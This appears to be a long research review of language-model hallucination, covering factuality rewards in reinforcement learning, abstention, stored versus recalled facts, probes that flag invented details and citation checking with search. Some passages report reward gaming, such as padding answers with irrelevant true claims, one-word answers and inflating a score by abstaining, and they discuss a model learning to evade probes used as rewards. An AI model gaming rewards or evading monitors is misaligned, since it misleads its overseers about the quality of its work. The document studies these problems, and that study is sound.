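A biography has no single correct answer for a checker to match. The obvious reward is the share of claims that evidence supports, as in FActScore, but a model can raise it by writing less. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, therefore combined three terms:

R = F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × B.

F is the number of supported claims, and T is the total number of claims. B is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards accuracy, the second rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance and overall quality. λ and μ set the weights of the second and third terms.

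The researchers first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to reason about facts before answering, then applied reinforcement learning. They cut fact-checking time from about two minutes per answer to under five seconds because reinforcement learning needs thousands of checks. The table gives averages over six tests of long answers.

| Reward | Supported share | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model's answers |
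|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and quality | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |

The version in the third row scores best on facts, but a judge preferred its answers only 37% of the time, because they contained more general statements that were true but irrelevant. In an early experiment, when a model was asked who Leon Wildes is, it replied that he is an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The researchers chose the last version as their main model, so their main result was obtained without the detail term. The first term still favours detail slightly, because one correct claim earns 1/2 and ten correct claims earn 10/11.

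With that version, unsupported claims fell by half and supported ones rose by 23%. This is better than knowledge-aligned SFT did on biographies, where it usually reduced correct claims along with errors. However, 52.9% of the claims in that version's biographies were still unsupported, down from 74.1%. The evaluation also relied on language models and web searches, with no human fact-checking.

Amatya and colleagues independently tried to reproduce five factuality methods, training the same Llama model with each. They found no significant improvement over the untrained model on four common tests, except in two results on long answers. When they reran Chen and colleagues' method in its original setup, the share of claims in biographies that were supported rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%, and the number of supported claims fell. But this rerun used a tenth of the original training and adjusted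 only a small set of added weights, so it is weak evidence about the full method.

The reproduction is more informative about reward gaming. After training with Chen and colleagues' reward, 36% of the model's biographies contained supported but irrelevant claims. The reward's quality term compares whole answers, so it can fail to penalize padding in an otherwise good one. A model trained on short questions with another method, FAITH, gave one-word answers to requests for long texts. The published KnowRL model improved its SimpleQA score mostly by abstaining, because the score excluded refusals. When Amatya and colleagues removed irrelevant claims from the count, the share of supported claims fell by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that gave long answers.

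A more accurate checker would not fix all of this. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models trained with RL to satisfy a list of criteria. Even when the checker applied the list correctly, a model's score could rise while its factual precision, relevance and conciseness got worse, because the list did not cover those qualities.

### What reasoning training did to abstention

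Developers mostly use RL to improve reasoning in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the final answer and abstaining earns nothing. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) measured the side effects in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They made math problems unanswerable, for instance by deleting a necessary condition, and told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. After ordinary RL on math, three of the four models refused at most 9% of the unanswerable questions on each of three tests, and the fourth refused at most 16%.

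In one problem, somebody erases a number from a list of consecutive integers, and the model has to find the erased number from the average of the rest. In the original problem, the list started with 1. Given a version without this detail, the model assumed there were 18 numbers and confidently answered 37.

The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" as the answer to those. Qwen2.5 7B's refusal rate rose from 1% to 81% on one set of unanswerable math problems, and from 1% to 94% on factual questions without an answer, such as where all aliens are located. Its accuracy on answerable problems changed by 0 to 2 points on four tests and fell from 55% to 47% on a fifth, which had only 40 problems. A smaller model, with 1.5 billion weights, hardly learned to refuse math problems.

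This repair teaches the model to recognize when a question lacks the information needed to answer it, which is often clear from the wording. That is narrower than learning to admit ignorance. On answerable problems, "I don't know" and a wrong answer both earned zero, so when the model couldn't solve one, only guessing could still earn a reward.

Rewarding only the final answer can also reinforce false statements earlier in the response. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) gives the example of a model that considers whether Mount Everest is in Arizona, rejects the idea and then answers correctly. RL makes the whole response more likely, including the false claim. The researchers collected such claims from six models during training and turned them into multiple-choice questions. After a model was rewarded for a response containing a false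 claim, it chose that claim 4.8 percentage points more often, compared with 0.2 points for false claims from questions outside its training. The increase was almost the same whether or not the model had retracted the claim. The models also became less likely to abstain on these questions.

The effect is modest, and picking a false option on a test is not the same as volunteering it in conversation. But 25–55% of the reasoning sentences contained false claims, so training had many to reinforce. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) proposes checking each reasoning sentence against evidence and rewarding the supported ones. Wei and colleagues tried three ways of rewarding good reasoning as well as good answers, and none improved TruthRL's score. They measured only the final answers and the quality of the reasoning, so they could have missed the kind of benefit that Atmakuru and Goyal's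 results suggest.

Reasoning models from early 2025 made more factual errors in several tests. Chen and colleagues found that 44.7% of the claims in DeepSeek-R1's long answers were supported, against 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning training. OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini reported hallucination rates of 33% and 48% on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures, compared with 16% for the older o1. But o3 also gave more correct answers than o1 (59% against 47%), which OpenAI attributed to o3 making more claims overall. Since o1 was also a reasoning model trained with RL, reasoning training alone can't explain the rise in hallucinations.

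Later models reversed at least part of it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, reports that the model was trained partly to make fewer factual errors, and that the reasoning version with web access had a hallucination rate 65% lower than o3's. The gap was much smaller in Wei and colleagues' tests, where GPT-5 was wrong on 28.3% of questions and o3 on 32.7%. GPT-5 also gave slightly fewer right answers. Gemini 4 Carbon's low error rate on AA-Omniscience also suggests that later models make fewer errors. None of these figures shows how much RL contributed, because the models differ in many other ways.

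According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), it is unresolved whether reasoning models hallucinate more. The survey cites evidence that training with both SFT and RL can reduce hallucination, while either one alone tends to increase it. TruthRL shows that RL alone does not always increase hallucination. It applied RL directly to models that had already gone through their developers' standard training, and the effect on hallucination depended on the reward.

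### Whether this refutes the claim about fine-tuning

TruthRL shows that fine-tuning, if the term includes RL, can reduce hallucination without losing correct answers. After training, the 70-billion-weight Llama made about a quarter fewer errors and answered as many questions correctly as before. The result is still consistent with the claim that fine-tuning can't remove every error, since the same model was wrong on 21% of the questions.

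The claim is also more persuasive if it concerns *simple* fine-tuning. SFT on correct answers raised the smaller Llama's error rate from 53% to 75%, and RL that treated abstention as an error raised it to 63%. Besides RL, the improvement required a reward that treats admitting ignorance differently from answering wrongly, a checker that recognizes correct answers in different words, and questions that do not lead the model to stop answering. These conditions are easier to meet for short factual questions than for reports or biographies, where the reward is easier to game.

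RL may also help a model answer more questions correctly. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that it can make a model reliably give correct answers that it previously gave only occasionally, without adding new knowledge. This works only if the model samples a correct answer often enough for RL to reward it. If the model never learned the fact, RL can reinforce only lucky guesses, and the most it can usefully teach the model is to abstain.

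## Telling missing knowledge from failed recall

When a language model gives a wrong date, it may never have stored the right one, or it may have stored it but failed to retrieve it. The two errors look the same to a user but need different remedies. If the fact is missing, the model can only abstain or search for it. If the fact is stored, better recall could correct the error, while training the model to say "I don't know" would only suppress an answer it could have given.

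Methods for keeping fine-tuning data within a model's knowledge mostly ignore this difference. They test only whether the base model answers correctly, so they treat facts it has stored but fails to recall as missing.

### Ten questions about one fact

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, developed a way to separate the two cases by looking only at a model's answers. Their test, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions about each. One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. The test works as follows:

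1. **Storage.** The model receives the Wikipedia text up to the point where Paterson's name appears. It either continues the text or answers a question about the missing name. The fact counts as stored if more than half of the model's answers are right on at least one of these two tasks, without step-by-step reasoning.
2. **Recall.** The model answers four questions without the text. Two ask for the bassist, and two work in reverse and ask for the band. The fact counts as recalled only if more than half of the answers to each question are right.
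3. **Recall with reasoning.** The model answers the same four questions after reasoning step by step.
4. **Recognition.** The model answers multiple-choice versions of the four questions.

A fact counts as a *recall failure* if it passes the storage test but fails the recall test. The researchers asked 13 models from Google and OpenAI every question eight times, with and without reasoning, collecting more than 4 million answers.

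GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall a quarter to a third of all the facts without reasoning and 11–12% with it. In GPT-5.2, recall failures accounted for more than 70% of the errors. Fewer than 5% of responses were abstentions or too vague to grade, so most of the failures were false answers. The models had instructions to give only a short answer, which may have discouraged them from abstaining.

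Larger models store more facts, but they don't necessarily recall a larger share of what they store. In Google's open Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that the model had not stored and could not work out fell from 85% at 1 billion weights to 23% at 27 billion. Recall failures became more common as the models grew, peaking at 40% of facts without reasoning and 33% with it.

The definitions exaggerate the gap between storage and recall. A model passes the storage test if it succeeds on either of two tasks, given a paragraph of hints, but passes the recall test only if it answers all four questions correctly. If it can name the bassist but not the band, the fact counts as a recall failure. However, GPT-5 still failed to recall about 17% of its stored facts when Calderon and colleagues counted only the questions that ran in the same direction as the text, so the strict definition explains only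 part of the gap.

On reverse questions, GPT-5 failed on 26% of stored facts. Earlier researchers called this weakness the "reversal curse" and often took it to mean that models store a fact in only one direction. Calderon and colleagues disagree, because reverse questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form. But a model that stores facts in only one direction could still answer the multiple-choice version. If asked which band a bassist plays in, it could start from the band's name in the options and recall the bassist.

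### How rare the tested facts are

Rare facts were much harder to recall than popular ones, even when a model had stored them. The table compares Gemini 3 Pro's results on facts from the most-viewed and least-viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages. The last row is calculated from the published gains.

| | Most-viewed pages | Least-viewed pages | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5.0 |
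| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21.3 |
| Stored facts recalled with reasoning | 95.9% | 83.4% | 12.5 |

Researchers had usually attributed errors on rare facts to a lack of storage capacity. These results suggest that for the strongest models and this kind of fact, recall is the bigger problem.

But "rare" here means rare for Wikipedia. Every fact comes from an article's opening summary, which other websites often copy. Calderon and colleagues also chose facts that models had probably stored, because they wanted to test small models too. They acknowledge that the results may not apply to other sources. The 95–98% therefore doesn't estimate how much of the world's information GPT-5 has stored. It doesn't cover information such as an unlisted person's birthday or the minutes of a council meeting. For that kind of information, the minimum error rate is set by facts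 that appear once or never in the training data.

Evidence from harder questions and smaller models suggests that missing knowledge is still a large part of the problem there. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They drew 1,000 answers to each question and compared several ways of scoring them. Two scores used the probability that the model would write the answer, and another used the probability that it would reply "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The last score came from a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to judge correctness from the model's internal activity. For each score, the researchers measured knowledge of a fact as

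K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) ÷ (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer).

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. The researchers paired each of two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", with each of four wrong ones. Scoring answers by the model's probability of writing them ranked three of the eight pairs correctly, asking the model about each answer ranked five correctly, and using the probe ranked all eight correctly. The model had enough information to pick the right company, but would usually have written the wrong one.

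On average across the three models, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best of the other scores. The difference was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was right. When Gekhman and colleagues added the right answer to the samples, the probe ranked it above every wrong one on 9% of all questions. So there is clear evidence of a stored answer for only about one in six of the questions that sampling never got right. A better probe might find more, but the models probably lacked many of the other answers.

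Such hidden knowledge is hard to use. Choosing the probe's highest-scoring answer among 1,000 candidates raised average accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the candidates. A high ranking also does not imply high confidence. The probe ranked the correct answer, "Volvo Buses", first with a score of just 0.465, so a system that required a score above 0.5 would have withheld it.

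### Why reasoning helps a model remember

Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models designed for reasoning had stored but couldn't recall directly. Among facts the models had not stored, it recovered at most about 20%. The questions require no deduction, so it isn't obvious why reasoning should help.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, looked for the mechanism using models that let users switch reasoning on or off. In one experiment, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with this filler on a corrected set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on simpler questions about authors and similar facts. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the model seems to benefit from the extra computation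 itself. On SimpleQA, the benefit grew up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined.

The content of the reasoning also matters. Without reasoning, the model answered "Jitari Malla" when asked for the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then took the facts from its reasoning, removed the one that revealed the answer, and supplied the rest with reasoning switched off. The model answered correctly, but it failed when they supplied filler of similar length. Across both sets of questions, lists of related facts worked considerably better than filler. Recalling one fact apparently makes related ones easier to recall.

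This way of remembering is risky because the model may invent the related facts. Gekhman and colleagues had a model with web search check every fact in the reasoning. On SimpleQA, final answers were right 41.4% of the time when all the checked facts were true, and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. For the simpler questions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Much of this difference arises because hard questions lead to errors in both the reasoning and the answer. When the researchers compared different attempts at the same question, attempts with false facts still had fewer right answers, but the difference was much smaller. Even that comparison doesn't prove that false facts cause wrong answers, since poor recall on a particular attempt could cause both.

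Using only attempts whose stated facts were all true would raise SimpleQA accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%. But checking those facts requires web search, and a system with web search could look up the answer directly. The result is more useful for training, because a developer could reward the model for stating true intermediate facts and then run it without search.

Reinforcement learning (RL) may also improve recall directly. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) found that telling reasoning models to think step by step helped them answer trivia, although the same instruction is unnecessary for mathematics. They conclude that these models do not reason in the best way for recall by default, and that RL with checkable answers can improve this reasoning.

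Reasoning takes more time and compute than answering directly. The leading models that Calderon and colleagues tested could recall 10–20% of the facts only by reasoning. To avoid reasoning about every question, a model would have to detect when its first answer is unreliable.

### Familiar names and the default refusal

Some models have internal signals for whether they recognise a name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) broke down a model's internal activity into *features*, patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept. Some features responded to athletes, films and other subjects the model knew, and others responded to unfamiliar ones. The researchers found these features in the base model, but changing them also changed how often the chat version refused to answer, so fine-tuning for chat had apparently made use of an existing signal.

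Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default and makes the model respond that it lacks information. When a question mentions someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known answer" features suppress the refusal and the model answers. The invented name Michael Batkin doesn't activate them, so the model declines to answer when asked which sport Batkin plays. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model quite consistently answered that Batkin played chess.

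The same thing can happen without any interference. If the model recognises a name but knows little else about the person, the familiar name may suppress the refusal, and the model invents a plausible answer. For example, when asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. Weakening the features for familiar names eventually made it decline instead.

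This mechanism would explain why models often hallucinate about subjects they have only partly learned. A model can recognise a name without having the requested fact, so if its refusal depends on the name, it will sometimes answer when it should refuse.

This account is incomplete, since Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts. The researchers also had to change the features by large amounts to get clear effects, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan.

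### Disagreement among answers

Internal signals could also help to detect errors as a model makes them. An older approach uses only the answers. *Semantic entropy*, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. Researchers group repeated answers by meaning, as the Apple team did to measure calibration, and the score is

H = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c),

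where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. If ten answers all agree, H is 0. If five give one date and five another, it is 0.69, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30. A high score suggests that the model is guessing.

The method works fairly well for short answers. But like the consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tested, it requires several responses and misses errors that the model repeats. For instance, Gemma's tendency to answer "BMW" would look like confidence. Grouping whole answers by meaning also becomes difficult when a long text contains many claims.

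### Probes that flag invented details

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations while a model is writing. They had models write long answers, then used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to label the details in each as supported or not. For each token, the probe computes

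p = σ(w · h + b).

Here h is the list of numbers representing the token in one of the model's late layers, w and b are the weights the probe learns, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. The score for a name or date is the highest p among its tokens. A stronger version also trains a small set of weights added to the model.

The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen error a higher score than a randomly chosen correct item, so guessing would score 0.5. The percentages are the share of errors each method catches when it wrongly flags 10% of correct items.

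| Test | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | Probe with added weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 (39%) | 0.87 (65%) | 0.90 (72%) |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 (26%) | 0.87 (65%) | 0.91 (71%) |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 (55%) | 0.95 (86%) | 0.98 (95%) |
| Mathematics | 0.79 (40%) | 0.86 (69%) | 0.88 (65%) |

The probes are clearly better than semantic entropy, but they still make many mistakes on long texts. Suppose an answer contains 60 names and dates, 12 of them invented. At the rates in the first row, the best probe would catch about nine of the 12 and wrongly flag about five of the 48 real ones, so more than a third of its warnings would be false.

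Some of these apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels. When the researchers planted errors in passages from Wikipedia, their labelling method found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. A human checker agreed with 84% of the method's labels in a sample of 50.

The simple probe adds almost no computation while a model is running, since it reuses numbers the model has already computed. Most of the work is in labelling the training data. The stronger version can change the model's behaviour, although a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions largely prevents this.

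Obeso and colleagues also used a probe to stop Llama whenever an answer to a SimpleQA question looked invented. Without the probe, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stricter settings made the remaining answers more reliable, but settings that reduced hallucination meaningfully also blocked about half of the correct answers. The researchers consider this impractical for real use.

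A warning from a probe also doesn't show whether the model lacks the right fact or has trouble recalling it. A probe trained on one model detected errors in other models' texts almost as well as in that model's own, so it can't rely only on signals that arise when a model is making up an answer. It probably works partly by detecting claims that look wrong. Because the method targets invented details, it can also miss a false connection between two real people.

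Other token-level detectors are separate models run on the finished text. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trained detectors with 0.6 to 8 billion weights on errors that four larger models had marked in mathematical solutions. They scored the detectors by F1, which combines the share of flagged tokens that are wrong with the share of wrong tokens that a detector flags. On one set of 500 problems, their smallest detector scored 63.6, while QwQ-32B, a reasoning model about 50 times larger, scored 55.1. But the smallest detector also flagged about 5% of the tokens in correct solutions, compared with 0.2% for QwQ-32B.

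Making the detector larger reduced false alarms but barely improved F1, which was 64.6 for the largest. These results are useful for checking mathematics, where the error is usually in the reasoning, but they are not evidence that a small detector would flag an invented court case, because it may not have stored the facts needed to recognise one.

### Using internal features as a training reward

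A probe is cheap enough to score answers during reinforcement learning, where checking every claim by web search can be very expensive. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, tried this at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. They trained Gemma 3 12B as follows:

1. One probe finds factual claims in the model's text, and another estimates whether each claim is false.
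2. When a claim looks false, the model receives a separate prompt asking it to keep, retract or correct the claim.
3. Two further probes score the response, one for retractions and one for corrections. They learned to do this from examples that Gemini 2.5 Pro had graded using web search.
4. The reward for RL is the probe's score multiplied by ratings for clarity and relevance.

The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. That figure includes the probes, which keep running after training, and the system generates 32 possible responses to each suspicious claim and picks the best. The researchers divide the reduction into three parts:

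| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims by itself | 10 |
| Corrections inserted in the text make the rest of the answer more careful | 35 |
| The system corrects or retracts false claims | 13 |

Only the first part comes from fine-tuning alone. The trained model did not achieve it by writing less, since it made about as many claims per answer as the original (63.4 compared with 63.6). The original model reached a reduction of roughly 31% without any training when the researchers added the monitoring probes and inserted the model's own corrections. Most of the headline result therefore comes from checking the text as the model writes it.

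The probes that monitor the text caught 56% of the false claims, and 85% of their warnings were right. Of the false claims they caught, the model corrected 22%, properly retracted 36% and mishandled the rest, so it corrected only about one in eight of all false claims. Retraction is the better response when the model hasn't stored the right answer, but the system has no separate test for whether it has.

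Prasad and colleagues estimate that scoring the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800 with the probes and would have cost about $344,000 using Gemini with web search. When the researchers used the probes to choose the best of 256 responses, the success rate was nearly 15 points higher than when they used Gemma's ratings of its own responses. Scores on most standard tests hardly changed, though MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2.

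Training against a detector could make it useless, because the model might learn to change its internal activity so that the probe no longer detects false claims. The reward would then be high even when the claims were false. To prevent this, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's text. The trained model therefore can't raise its reward by changing its internal activity alone, but it could still learn to write false claims that the probes miss.

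The researchers found no sign of this after 360 training steps. Gemini also judged, without using the probes, that the responses had improved. The reward probes were equally good at selecting responses using the trained model's activity or the frozen copy's. Gemini had also graded the probes' training examples, so its judgment is not fully independent, although the researchers checked samples by hand. The probes that detect false claims were never part of the reward, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would still work if the model were trained against them directly. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that longer training might lead the model to evade the reward probes as well.

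## Answering from sources and checking the answer

A detector can flag a doubtful claim, but it can't supply a fact that the model never learned. Training can't teach a model about events that happen after the training ends. Private information, such as a company's contracts or a patient's records, is missing from the training data, and few developers would want it in a model that serves everybody. A very rare fact may appear on only one web page, which is often too little for the model to remember it. A system that looks things up can use all of these facts, because it only has to find the right document when somebody asks.

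The full procedure has six steps:

1. Decide whether the question needs a search.
2. Retrieve relevant passages from the web or a private collection.
3. Write an answer from the passages, with a citation for each factual claim.
4. Split the answer into single claims.
5. Check each claim against the source it cites, usually with a second model.
6. Correct or delete the claims that fail, or abstain if too little is left.

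### Deciding when to search

The first step depends on how well the model can judge its own knowledge. In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models about real but obscure artworks and papers, and about ones they had made up. One question asked for the dimensions of "Surface 6" by the painter Abir Karmakar, and another asked which gallery represents "Fragments of the Lost Meridian", which doesn't exist. The models abstained more often on the invented works and guessed more often about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure work leaves just enough of a trace in the training data to prompt a guess. If so, a model that searches only when it would otherwise abstain won't search on many of the questions where searching would help most.

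Models can also mistake recent events for fabrications. *We Called a Real Release a Hallucination* (Churchill, 2026) describes how a small company's news triage dismissed a real Anthropic announcement as probably fabricated because a detail about relocking a quantum computer's laser seemed too odd to be true. Fetching the page showed that the announcement was real. This is a single anecdote, but it supports searching by default for anything recent, however confident the model is.

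### Easy questions and hard ones

With web search, a language model can answer nearly all short factual questions correctly. GPT-5 answered about half of SimpleQA correctly from memory in the open-rubric experiment, while Fan and colleagues cite a score of 95.1% for its reasoning version with web search. About 3% of the test's questions are thought to contain errors, so there is little room for improvement.

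OpenAI measured a hallucination rate on biographies of 3.7% for the reasoning version of GPT-5 without browsing and 1.0% with it. On Google's FACTS test, the gap between models was also smaller with search. According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% from memory and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.6%, but with search they scored 83.8% and 73.2%. The memory and search scores come from separate tasks, so the gains are only a rough guide to the effect of search.

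Fan and colleagues designed HalluHard to be difficult even with search. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half of the research questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. After each of the first two answers, another model writes a natural follow-up question, so every conversation has three turns. Each question includes an instruction to cite sources in the text.

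To limit costs, the researchers used 100 opening questions in each of the first three fields and checked up to five claims per answer, or at most 1,500 claims per field. A claim counts as hallucinated if its source doesn't exist, the citation is wrong, or the source doesn't fully support it. In programming, where citations are rare, an answer counts as hallucinated if it contains any invented package, import or function.

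The table gives the hallucination rates without search and then with it. Gemini 3 Pro has only the first figure.

| Field | GPT-5.2 thinking | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 33.5% → 35.6% | 44.8% → 33.0% | 46.0% |
| Research | 75.3% → 52.6% | 84.0% → 29.6% | 84.1% |
| Medical | 74.0% → 48.8% | 85.6% → 29.2% | 85.9% |
| Programming | 32.2% → 15.8% | 25.7% → 29.0% | 31.7% |
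| Average | 53.8% → 38.2% | 60.0% → 30.2% | 61.9% |

Search halved the average hallucination rate for Claude Opus 4.5, the best result of any model. But with search, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal questions and Opus slightly worse on programming. On legal questions, more reasoning helped GPT-5.2 more than search did, and its rate was 25.7% at the highest reasoning setting without search. Opus gained almost nothing from more reasoning, with rates between 44.7% and 46.2% at all three settings.

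The 30% failure rate for Opus can include true statements, because a statement fails if its citation has the wrong year or if the source supports only part of it. The rate also averages the share of failed claims in three fields with the share of failed whole answers in programming. Readers see whole answers, however, and these can contain several claims. If 30% of claims fail independently, an answer with five claims has an 83% chance of containing at least one failure. Failures probably cluster in the harder answers, which would lower that figure.

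These models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better. HalluHard also doesn't measure coverage.

*Hallucination-Free?* (2025), an earlier study by Magesh and colleagues at Stanford, reported that leading AI legal research tools, which retrieve legal documents before they answer, hallucinated 17 to 33% of the time. HalluHard, which reuses 200 of that study's questions, reports rates of 33.0% and 35.6% for models with search. These rates suggest that a model with ordinary web search is still not a safe substitute for reading the case. They do not show that the problem has got worse, because HalluHard tests general-purpose chatbots instead of legal products, adds follow-up questions and counts single claims.

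### Where citations go wrong

Search mostly fixes one kind of failure, in which the model cites a source that doesn't exist or incorrectly describes the one it cites. The next table breaks down the failures on research questions. The middle column is the total minus the first column.

| Model | Source missing or cited wrongly | Real source that doesn't support the claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
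| GPT-5.2 thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking, with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

With search, both models cited far fewer missing or misdescribed sources, consistent with the general decline in invented references. But GPT-5.2 cited real papers for claims they didn't support almost as often with search as without it. This error is harder to notice because the link works and the title looks relevant. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. A model with only a title and a search snippet may fill in the details from memory.

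Claude's better results may come partly from its choice of sources. It cited encyclopedias much more often than GPT-5.2, which cited more research papers. An encyclopedia article is easy to open and states its facts plainly, so a claim based on it is more likely to pass HalluHard's check. HalluHard checks whether a source supports a claim, but not whether the source is reliable. An accurate summary of an unreliable website would pass, as would one of a court decision that a higher court has since overturned. A system for doctors or lawyers therefore needs a separate check on the date and authority of each source.

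Errors can also carry over from one answer to the next, because the model's input includes its earlier answers. On research questions, GPT-5.2 without reasoning gave 166 incorrect references in its first answers and repeated 34 of them (about 20%) later. Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256 (4%).

Hallucination rates rose over the three turns in law, research and medicine. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own mistakes. The repeated references seem too few to fully explain the rise, and follow-up questions may simply ask for more obscure details. In programming, the rate fell as the questions moved from building a whole program to fixing one function. If mistakes do build up, a system should check each answer before adding it to the conversation, instead of only the last one.

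### One citation through the check

HalluHard's checker uses GPT-5 mini as its judge. In an example from the paper, an answer states that SimpleQA, which it attributes to Wei and colleagues (2024), contains challenging questions on diverse topics and time-sensitive knowledge. The check goes as follows:

1. **Extract.** A model picks out the claim together with its citation. It skips sources that the answer lists without using them to support anything.
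2. **Search.** A planning model writes a query and receives five candidate sources. It can refine the query and search again, up to five times, and stops when it has enough evidence.
3. **Fetch.** In each round, the system downloads up to two web pages and one PDF, in this case the SimpleQA paper. It then selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
4. **Check the source.** The paper exists, and the authors and year are correct, so the citation passes.
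5. **Check the content.** The paper says that the answers to its questions should not change over time. That contradicts "time-sensitive", so the claim fails.

The claim counts as hallucinated, although most of it is true. A check that only confirmed the paper's existence would have passed it. SAFE, an older checker, might also have passed it, because it uses only search-engine snippets, which may not include the relevant sentence.

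HalluHard stops at the verdict because its purpose is to score models. A working system would also revise the sentence, here by deleting two words. It should then check the new version, because the revision can introduce new errors.

### What checking costs and how often it is wrong

Two postgraduate students took around ten hours to check ten answers to research questions by hand. The answers contained more than 120 claims in total, and the checking was slow because the students first had to understand the papers. An automatic check of ten answers cost about $0.11 in search calls, plus fees for GPT-5 mini. The total was about a third of the cost of having an OpenAI model search and judge by itself.

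The next table shows how often each checker agreed with the judgement that the two students reached together. The first row shows how often the students agreed with each other.

| Checker | Is the source real and correctly cited? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| One student against the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| SAFE | 94.0% | 81.8% |
| OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| HalluHard's checker | 97.0% | 87.9% |

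HalluHard's checker is as good as a person at confirming that a source exists. On whether the source supports the claim, it disagreed with the students in about one case in eight, which is better than the other automatic checkers but worse than a second human. The sample is small, so the differences between checkers are uncertain, and the results may not hold for law or medicine. Gaps of a few points between models on HalluHard are also weak evidence of a real difference.

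Even an imperfect checker can be very useful. Suppose an answer has 100 claims, 30 of them unsupported, and the checker misjudges 12% of each kind. It would correctly flag about 26 unsupported claims and wrongly flag about 8 supported ones. Deleting every flagged claim would leave about 62 supported claims and 4 unsupported ones, reducing the unsupported share from 30% to about 6%. The system could keep some of the 8 wrongly flagged claims by searching again before it deletes anything.

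### When the search comes back empty

A search may return a page that doesn't contain the answer, and the model has to notice that it's missing. Newer models are often good at this. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench* tested whether models would invent evidence when asked about a figure that did not appear in a long document. Claude Fable 5, working as an agent, scored 100%, GPT-5.5 scored 98.1% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 81.4%.

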